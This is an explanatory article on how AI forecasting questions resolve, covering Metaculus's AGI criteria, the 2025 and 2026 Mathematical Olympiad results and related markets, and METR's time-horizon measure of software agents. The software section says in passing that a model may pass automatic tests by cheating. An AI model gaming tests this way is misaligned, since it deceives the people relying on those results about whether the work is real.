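A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can only interpret by using common sense. In "The jug did not fit under the tap because it was too tall", "it" must be the jug. One version the criteria accept is WinoGrande, a harder set from 2019 that replaces the pronoun with a blank. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that when WinoGrande was released, people scored 94% on it and the best model scored 79.1%, although models already scored above 90% on the original challenge. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande when given a few worked examples.

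The answers to WinoGrande's test set are private, so researchers usually report results on its 1,267 validation sentences instead. GPT-4, released in 2023, would have needed about 32 more correct answers on that set to reach 90%, and a current model would very probably reach it. However, the validation answers are public and may be in a new model's training data, so a resolver would have to decide whether such a score counts as "robust". Even so, ordinary published results come closer to the test as written for this item than for any other.

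The SAT item looks easy now. The 75th percentile in 2016 was a score of 600, and systems that solve Olympiad problems should have little trouble with the mathematics. In December 2024, 394 forecasters gave a 70% probability on a separate Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*.

The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data makes this item hard to meet. The limit was presumably meant to separate learning mathematics from memorising old papers, and training on other mathematics problems is allowed if they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams". But developers train large models on huge collections of web text, which they rarely publish and which almost certainly contain more than ten past or practice exams. A laboratory could filter out the exams and train a new model, but this would be very expensive and have no commercial purpose. An ordinary model's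 high score therefore doesn't meet the item, even though it shows the mathematical ability.

### All 24 rooms

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes three levels of 24 rooms each. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Rewards are so rare that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no feedback. After 50 million frames, a program that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations had seen 15 rooms, while the same program without the bonus had seen two.

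A specialised program had beaten the game before the Metaculus question opened. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced the result. Whether a system meets this requirement therefore depends on how quickly it learns, what help it gets, and whether the same system can do the other three tasks.

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) reports the closest published match, a set of 50 Go-Explore runs. Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of the runs, after a median of 42 million frames, or 194 hours, which is almost twice the permitted time. It also restarts from saved snapshots of the game, which a player with standard controls cannot do, and relies on human knowledge of the game to organise what it has found.

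*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes a program, Wayfarer, that comes closer to the required conditions but is further from the time limit. Wayfarer learns from the screen and plays one game at a time without snapshots. It discovers skills, such as descending a ladder, and chooses among them instead of planning every movement separately. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored higher than the three programs in the paper's comparison, but no higher than the human reference. It trained for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours.

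Neither program can hold a conversation or sit an exam, and the general-purpose models that can do both have done badly at the game in published tests. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played without any training on the game and scored 0, against 4,753 for the human reference. It correctly identified the goal, fetching the key, but could not carry out the moves. GPT-4o is now old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models cope far better with unfamiliar games. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a language model paired with a game-learning program, but only in the first room, and the researchers defined in advance the four locations and one object the planner uses. Nobody appears to have published an attempt by a general-purpose system to explore all 24 rooms in 100 hours.

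Forecasters have repeatedly expected faster progress on this game than occurred. The item refers to a "closely-related question", Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. For Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), 35 people predicted the February 2023 record for programs without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median was 1.08 million points, but the actual record was 43,791, less than a third of their lower quartile. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) still expected that by February 2026 a system would learn the game in under 30 minutes. Some of these errors may have occurred because laboratories lost interest, since they gain little from improving their scores on a game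 that others have declared solved.

### Why the last item sets the date

The question requires a conjunction, meaning that every item has to be true at once. If $T_i$ is the date on which some system first meets item $i$, and $T$ the date on which a single system meets them all, then

$$T \geq \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

The probability of success by a given date therefore cannot exceed the probability for the least likely item, and it is usually lower. If four items are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four succeed is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. It would be 0.9 if the items always succeeded or failed together, and 0.6 if their failures never overlapped.

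The effect on a median date is larger. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four items a 50% chance of being achieved by the end of 2027. If the items are independent, the chance that all four will be achieved by then is one in sixteen. Each would need a probability of about 84% for the chance of all four to reach 50%. Someone who estimates the four medians separately and reports the latest will therefore tend to give too early a date.

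A better model tends to improve at several tasks together, so independence is a poor assumption for the abilities themselves. It is a more reasonable assumption for the practical obstacles, which don't disappear when a model becomes more intelligent. One item needs an organiser with informed judges, another needs a model trained on filtered data, and a third needs somebody willing to devote computing time to an Atari game.

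An item that nobody tests can therefore keep the question open after the capability exists. Backdating only partly solves this. If a system released in 2026 could explore all 24 rooms but nobody tried until 2029, its capabilities would not have been public in 2026, and the date under a literal reading would be 2029. A developer could avoid the wait by announcing that its system qualifies, but it would probably need to run the tests first to be credible.

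### What "unified" excludes

The criteria require a "unified" system and exclude one "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for the listed tasks. This prevents developers from attaching a specialised game-playing program to a chatbot and presenting the pair as one system. Examples of sufficient integration include a system that can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. This is not meant as a separate test of introspection.

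Critics object that the clause limits how developers build a system but barely limits what they train it to do. Developers could fine-tune (further train) an existing language model on Winograd sentences, SAT mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would then do all of these tasks, with no separable game-playing part, and could talk about each of them. It would be one system by any ordinary description, but its success would be little evidence that it could do a fifth task. Training on the four might even make it worse at others.

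Defenders of the question reply that a system that isn't fairly general would struggle to do four such different tasks, and that nobody has built the specially trained model. The second point is weak evidence, because there is no reward for building that model, which would explain its absence equally well. The first depends on how much special training the tasks require. A model that learned the game in 100 hours with no other preparation would support the defenders, while one trained on thousands of hours of similar games would support the critics.

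A current model working as a software agent can write and run programs, so it might respond to the game by writing its own version of Go-Explore. The model would have produced the sub-system itself, as a human engineer might, but a separate program would be playing. The wording does not make clear whether that counts.

### The stricter question

The second question dates from August 2020 and drops the word "weakly". Its tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", and again one unified system must do them all. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the question from March 15, 2026.

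The system must first pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and "to successfully unmask the computer as an impostor". The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators find the test well designed. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes and used only text, so they do not test this requirement.

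The second requirement is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from "human-readable instructions". The system may use whatever robotic hardware it needs. Lintunen and Machado cite a robot that outplays elite table tennis players, but playing the one sport it was trained for is a much narrower skill than following an unfamiliar manual. A single success would meet the requirement, but no laboratory appears to have demonstrated the assembly.

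For breadth of knowledge, the system must average at least 90% on a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. A pass is hard to interpret because models may have seen some of the questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 of the questions against text available online and classed 13.8% as contaminated in this way. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. On a set of 100 questions, rewording them to refer to things indirectly lowered the average score of six models by 7.0 points. The criteria don't correct for contamination, so a model scoring 92% could pass only because it had already seen some of the questions, although samples this small give only a rough idea of the effect.

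The last item is a programming test. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the question, the system must reach at least 90% strict accuracy on interview-level problems from the APPS problem set. It gets one answer per problem, whereas the other items leave this part of elicitation, the number of attempts, unspecified.

The same text lets a committee of the question's author and two AI experts resolve the question by majority vote, even if nobody has demonstrated the system. In the weaker question, the committee votes only to settle disputes. The lack of a model car test is therefore less of an obstacle than the lack of an Atari test, because the committee could infer from other evidence that the system can build the car.

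Some people doubt that a system meeting all these conditions would deserve to be called AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves after the Metaculus question does. Its creator will choose No if comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and Yes if the label seems absurd. In doubtful cases, the creator may poll a few AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, the creator asks whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it lacks only scale and resources. The probability of Yes was 76% in April 2026, though the market was very small and the figure reflects only a few opinions. The market still shows that people can disagree about whether a question's detailed criteria match its headline.

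### Changes to the wording

Forecasters have answered differently worded versions of the weaker question. An early quotation of it, apparently from 2020, defines "an artificial general intelligence", while the copy from March 2023 defines an "AI system" and uses "weakly general" in the title. The four tasks are the same in both. The new title fits the criteria better, but anyone who remembered the old label may have kept treating the question as one about full AGI.

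The limit on SAT exams appears in both the early quotation and the March 2023 copy, so it was not added late. Another quotation ends the item at "images of the exam pages". It has no date or notice of an edit, and whoever copied it may have shortened the sentence. A forecaster who relied on it would think the item much easier than someone who read the full version would.

Manifold's mirror of the stricter question requires at least 75% accuracy on every subject in the Hendrycks test as well as a 90% average, but the copy of the question from March 2026 requires only the average. The 75% minimum was one of several requirements a system had to meet, and meeting it meant passing all 57 subjects. A system with an independent 99% chance of reaching 75% in each subject would pass them all only 56% of the time. The minimum was probably removed before March 2026, but the two copies don't show when.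 The link to the model car in the later copy leads to an archived page from January 9, 2025, so somebody edited at least that part of the criteria on or after that day.

### How the median moved

According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, forecasters in May 2023 gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the weaker question's criteria by July 2024. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. The question had not resolved by that day, and twelve days later the median was October 17, 2027. In later readings, the median was even further away.

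| Reading | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Undated copy, 1,523 forecasters | October 21, 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |

The last row comes from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions. In the nine months before that row's date, the weaker question's median forecast moved ten months later, so the expected wait stayed at about two years. Leading models improved a great deal over the same period, so the question's rules may seem to explain the delay.

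Part of the movement, however, is due to the passage of time alone. The undated copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a lower quartile of December 25, 2025, and an upper quartile of March 30, 2032. If nobody had changed their mind and no system had qualified by the first of those dates, the earliest quarter of the probability would have dropped out, and the new median would have been the old 62.5th percentile, probably around 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was earlier than that, so forecasters seem to have become more optimistic, though not by enough to stop the median from moving later. The comparison is rough because new people had joined and some of the old forecasts may have been out of date.

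The same effect helps explain why the forecast for the stricter question moved earlier instead, from June 2033 to October 2032. Its lower quartile in October 2025 was October 2028, so little of its probability was on dates that had passed by the following summer.

Metaculus also lets users list "key factors" behind a forecast, but these don't help separate views about AI progress from readings of the rules. On the March 2026 copy, a loss of funding for AI companies is labeled "Earlier" and more reliable agents "later", which looks like a mistake. A median date also doesn't show which requirement a forecaster is waiting for AI to meet. On the Manifold market about 2025, one trader who bet 500 units of play money on No gave Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system as reasons.

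## Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad: one result, several verdicts

Unlike the Atari test, which may never be run, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) takes place every July. More than 600 school students attempt the same six problems, and AI developers can test their systems on them as soon as the students have finished. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Forecasters had written many questions about whether AI would win gold that year, and these scores counted as Yes under some questions' rules and No under others.

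### How proofs earn points and medals

Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. They have to prove their answer to every problem, even when the answer is only a number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote shortly before the 2025 contest that human experts score each proof from 0 to 7, give partial credit sparingly, and award at most one point for a correct answer without a proof.

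The number of points needed for gold depends on how well the students do. Roughly the top 8% receive gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five. The cutoff was 35 points in 2025. A year later it was 29, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

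Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric". People and AI systems find different problems hard, but the gold cutoff depends only on the students' scores. If the problems happen to be easy for AI systems but hard for students, the cutoff falls, and an AI system can reach gold more easily without being any better at mathematics.

Luck also affects results near the cutoff. Neither system scored any points on the sixth problem in 2025, so losing one point on any other problem would have meant silver. A system with a 95% chance of full marks on each of the other five problems would score all 35 points only 77% of the time.

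### Two claims of 35 points

Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google worked with the organisers, and the IMO's coordinators graded the solutions. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

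OpenAI ran its own test of an experimental language model. According to its announcement, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and a score became final once all three agreed. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's claim that the model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google also reported that its model worked within the time limit, and in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison notes that it had no tools or internet access either.

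OpenAI chose its own graders, but it also published the proofs, which makes this less of a weakness. The proofs are in clipped, odd English, and some readers found them almost impossible to follow, but Mowshowitz reasoned that somebody would have spotted an error serious enough to lose points. Official grading would have mattered more if one of the proofs had been borderline.

It is harder to check how the systems produced their proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes, imagined a team leader who bends the rules for the students. The leader might give them several days, reword the problems, let all six work together, or submit only the best of their solutions. If none was good enough, the leader could quietly withdraw the team. Tao thought students who might not reliably win even bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of these altered ones.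 He declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method the developers had not disclosed in advance.

Google's official grading only partly addresses Tao's concerns. Dolinar's statement covers the solutions but not the computing power or selection used to produce them, and Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints for the IMO. Mowshowitz replied that such details matter mainly when comparing models. He argued that nearly all high-school students would score zero even with most of the advantages Tao described.

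The two companies also disagreed about why only one of them had official graders. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the organisers had invited his company only to a version of the contest in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. It announced its result on Saturday, July 19, after the closing ceremony. Google waited for the organisers' permission and announced its result on Monday.

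### Five markets on one event

Three Manifold users wrote questions about the 2025 contest. The broadest was jack's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*. Lovre's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) counted only models that some members of the public could already use, and RichBran's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had a similar restriction. A fourth user, Austin, based *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on a bet between two AI researchers. Polymarket, where people trade with real money, also had a question.

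| Market | Main condition | Outcome | Decisive clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack | Gold-level score within human time limits, without the internet, reported within a month | Yes under its rules | Private models were eligible |
| Lovre | Model accessible to some of the public before the contest | Resolved No on July 29, 2025 | Public access |
| RichBran | Model released, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest | No under its rules, unless later software counts | Prior publication |
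| Polymarket | Gold medal, with two outside projects as the sources | Last trades at 99.9 cents on No | The named sources |
| Austin | Either bettor acknowledges that an AI has succeeded | Resolved Yes | The bettors' own judgement |

The entries for jack and RichBran show how their rules apply to the two results and are not recorded rulings. The rules for jack's question on Manifold are simple to apply. They required a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems from a system that had not seen them. They allowed unlimited computing power during the exam and accepted proofs in either Lean or ordinary language. Google's result met these terms and appeared well within the month.

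Both of the stricter Manifold markets excluded Google's and OpenAI's models because they were still private. The one possible route left to Yes was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. Two researchers reported that it solved five problems when they added scaffolding, software that made the model check and revise its work. On RichBran's market, a trader found a footnote saying that the researchers had given small hints for the first two problems. The trader argued that scaffolding written after the contest should not count in any case, but admitted having a stake in the outcome. The rules did not mention scaffolding, so RichBran would have had to decide whether "an AI model" included it.

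Lovre ruled against the claim and relied instead on MathArena, a project that had tested public models on the same problems and found none close to gold. In the comments on Manifold, Lovre argued that once solutions are public, researchers can steer a model towards them without meaning to, and joked that putting the solutions in the prompt was certain to solve all six problems. Lovre promised to pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice their lost winnings if somebody found a prompt that brought the old models to gold on the 2025 Olympiad and to gold or close to it on the 2026 one.

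A clause about training data could also have changed the verdict. One reader of *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gave an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems a 30–35% chance of gold by 2026. Google's system would not meet that condition. On Kalshi, a real-money US exchange, the question *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* explicitly allowed such training because human contestants also practise on old problems.

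### What the named sources changed

Polymarket's question attracted about $1 million in trades from 929 traders, according to Struct, a site that displays the platform's trading records. Under the opening rule, the answer would be Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025. The rules then listed the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize as the resolution sources. The answer would be Yes if either demonstrated that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

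Neither source is part of the IMO, and each has its own conditions. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the contest. Traders on Manifold also understood it to require both problems and proofs to be in Lean. Google and OpenAI kept their models private and submitted proofs in English, so they met neither requirement. The company Harmonic also solved the five easier problems, with formal proofs, but it too would have had to release its system before the contest.

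In the last trades on Struct, No cost 99.9 cents and Yes 0.1 cents. Traders were therefore almost certain of No, though Struct's record lists no official outcome. The IMO's president had publicly confirmed a gold-level score months before the deadline, so the best explanation for the price is the choice of sources.

A trader who had bet on Yes could still have argued from a gap in the rules, which specified what would happen if one of the sources declared a winner, but not if the IMO confirmed a score and no source declared a winner. Another trader could have answered that students receive medals and AI systems do not, so even Google had only a "gold medal score". On July 19, Jiang posted OpenAI's announcement in the Grand Challenge's chat channel (*openai claiming gold medal results*, 2025), and others there mentioned the three graders and the missing sixth solution. Nobody could reasonably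 treat that conversation as a declaration that OpenAI had won the challenge.

Kalshi used a similar rule, with verification by the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets", the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. Read literally, the "and" would require both to agree, whereas Polymarket needed only one. A Yes share cost about 30 cents on Kalshi in spring 2025. A trader on jack's market noticed that the real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. Averaging the prices to estimate how fast AI was improving would have mixed two different questions.

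Polymarket's headline was about whether an AI had won gold, but its source clause was about what two projects would report. Metaculus asks question writers to choose between asking what happened and asking what a source reports. A fallback to the IMO's own statements would have made the headline and the source clause match much more closely, though the writer would still have had to say whether a gold-level score counts as a medal.

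### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed AI progress and found a rare prediction on which they clearly disagreed, which was whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). To count, the AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within its time limits.

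They bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit", and if none did, Christiano would receive about an eighth of a bit. A bit here means a doubling of the weight an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. The amounts follow from the probabilities each man had assigned to what happened, taking the two figures as exactly 8% and 16%:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} = \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

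Christiano stood to lose more because he considered gold especially unlikely. A reader objected that doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky would be far too strong a reaction, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and he set a rule in advance for identifying it. Problem 6 would count as the hardest, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, solved problem 6, which almost no student managed. But according to Epoch AI, problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. Google's systems had also taken up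 to three days on some problems, so they would have missed the time limit anyway. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and neither Google nor OpenAI solved it.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold how he would judge a claim of gold. The developers had to finalize the software, hardware and settings before seeing the problems. They could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best one. A system could generate many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit for each problem. For any attempt made within a week of the contest, he would trust the developers unless there were clear signs that they had adjusted the system after a failure. He also expected companies to grade their own proofs and would accept their conclusions if they looked defensible, so OpenAI did not need official graders to meet his standard.

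Christiano and Yudkowsky had left one difference in their terms unresolved. Christiano required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had given a probability of more than 16% to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders on Manifold debated whether a model released in early 2025 could settle the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Austin had already said that either man's word would be enough to resolve the market as Yes, even if the other disagreed.

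After OpenAI's announcement, one reader of Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standard but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market rose to 93% and later resolved Yes, with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won the bet on gold. Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem had proved correct in all four contests.

Manifold also ran a second version of the market, with the same wording, as a sweepstakes with prizes beyond play money. It cancelled that version in December 2024, and a comment on the site explained that the criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes. Relying on the bettors' judgement was acceptable for play money but too vague for a market with real prizes.

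### What five easier problems could show

Christiano had written in 2022 that an AI gold should raise his probability of transformational AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, with a smaller increase if the AI won without solving the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) went further and argued that the medals were almost uninformative about new mathematical abilities, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who calls a problem rated 50 "brutal".

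| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The solved problems were all rated 25 or below. In May 2025, Google had already reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The sixth problem was one of only three since 2000 that Chen rated 50. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, where a moderate improvement might have shown. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

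Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that an older system would solve each of the five easier problems with a probability of 0.90 and a better one with 0.95, and that their chances on the sixth are 0.01 and 0.02. The better system is then only about 1.3 times as likely to produce the result that occurred:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^5 \times \frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 1.3$$

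An observer would learn much more from a single problem that the older system would solve 20% of the time and the better one 70% of the time. A correct proof would be 3.5 times as likely from the better system, and a failure about 2.7 times as likely from the older one. A contest is therefore a useful proxy for progress only if its problems are near the limit of what the systems can do.

Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each system had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. In the calculation above, if the older system solved each easier problem only 70% of the time, the better one would be about 4.6 times as likely to solve all five. That lower rate may be closer to the real one. When MathArena tested the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model chose the best of 32 of its own drafts for each try. In the best of four tries, it still solved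 only the problem rated 25, although it earned substantial partial credit on two others.

Human difficulty ratings are also an imperfect measure of AI progress, because a problem that is easy for people can be hard for models. The first problem was the easiest for people, but no public model in MathArena's tests solved it. The experimental models did, though they needed paragraphs of algebra to establish that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, which a person can see at a glance. Their success set them apart from the public models, even though the problem's rating of 5 suggests that solving it should not have counted as evidence of progress.

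Before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Models from Google and OpenAI both solved problem 3. But more than 15% of the students also solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years, so its position on the paper was a poor guide to its difficulty.

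Mowshowitz considered the result more significant because general language models had produced the proofs, whereas the 2024 system was built for mathematics and needed people to translate the problems first. The result also came earlier than most forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts for an AI gold, which moved from 2043 as of July 2021 to 2026 as of July 2024. These points are compatible with Epoch AI's argument. A more general system had reached a level that a specialised one had already reached, and the medal could not show whether it had gone any further.

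### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) said that their systems had solved all six problems of the 2026 contest in Shanghai. Huawei's system was Celia, and Xiaohongshu's was dots-note-3.0. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reported that seven of the 666 students also scored 42 out of 42.

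Xiaohongshu described a procedure that would address several of Tao's concerns. It said companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the company also said that nobody could give the model hints, edit its answers or choose among several solutions. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) reports the company's claim that the Olympiad's organisers graded the proofs.

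None of these reports quotes the organisers confirming either score, though they may well have done so, and none names the people who graded Celia's proofs. In 2025, by contrast, Dolinar publicly confirmed Google's score. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) nevertheless presented Xiaohongshu's perfect score as fact. The companies also did not publish enough about computing power or the number of attempts for outsiders to compare the two systems.

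Other models may have done equally well. Deedy Das, an investor, said that he gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42, the maximum. His test was informal, and The Standard does not report who graded it. If he was right, the contest had become too easy to distinguish between the leading systems.

Polymarket had meanwhile opened a new question, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* (2025), on November 12, 2025, almost four months after Google's officially graded result, yet the rules named the same two sources. In June 2026, before the contest, Struct showed Yes trading at 82 cents. By August, after the companies had announced their perfect scores, Polymarket showed Yes at 22%.

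The market probability that AI would win was thus much lower even though the news about AI was better. Traders had probably read the source clause more closely by then, but only about $10,000 had been traded, and a few orders can move a market that small. Xiaohongshu has promised to release dots-note-3.0 as open source "in the near future", but the Grand Challenge required a release before the contest began. The question stays open until December 31, 2026.

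## Software tasks: when a passed test is not a success

A computer can grade many programming tasks by running the submitted code against tests, without the human grader that an Olympiad proof needs. This makes AI progress easier to measure in software, and many forecasting questions resolve based on the results. But a passed test is only a proxy for useful work, because a program's maintainers may reject code that passes, a model may pass by cheating, and the tests are sometimes wrong.

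### From passes to a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure built on such tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

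To measure the length of a task, METR pays skilled people to do it and takes the geometric mean of their times, an average that is less affected by very slow attempts. It counts only successful attempts, so a "four-hour task" is one that takes four hours for people who complete it. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length.

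An agent, which is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, then attempts every task several times. METR marks each run as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a score on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance. It then fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

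$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length, measured by how long it takes a human, *h* is the horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{\beta}$. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

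The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster. The horizon also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its chance of success on individual tasks of about that length was often far from 50%. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

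### Moving the bar from 50% to 80%

An employer may have little use for an agent that fails half the time. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's original study according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
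| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the length at which the curve reaches it is

$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta} = 120 \times 2^{-2.31} \approx 24 \text{ minutes}$$

The same runs therefore give a horizon of two hours or 24 minutes, depending on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives similar real figures for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both had doubled about every 200 days. At 99%, the curve in the example would give a horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

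The 80% horizon is also calculated from *h* and β, which together fix the whole curve, rather than measured separately. In notes on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose the agent in the example improves on long tasks, and the best fit becomes *h* = 2.5 hours and β = 0.45. Its 80% horizon then drops from 24 minutes to 18, even if the agent does no worse on short tasks.

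A handful of long tasks can strongly affect the fit. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

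### What maintainers would merge

Even a precise horizon would only measure how often agents pass automatic checks. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers, the people who look after a software project, would accept work that passes. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, such as reported bugs, from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, a model changes the project's code and an automatic grader tests the change. In ordinary work, a maintainer would read the change and either merge it into the official code or ask for revisions.

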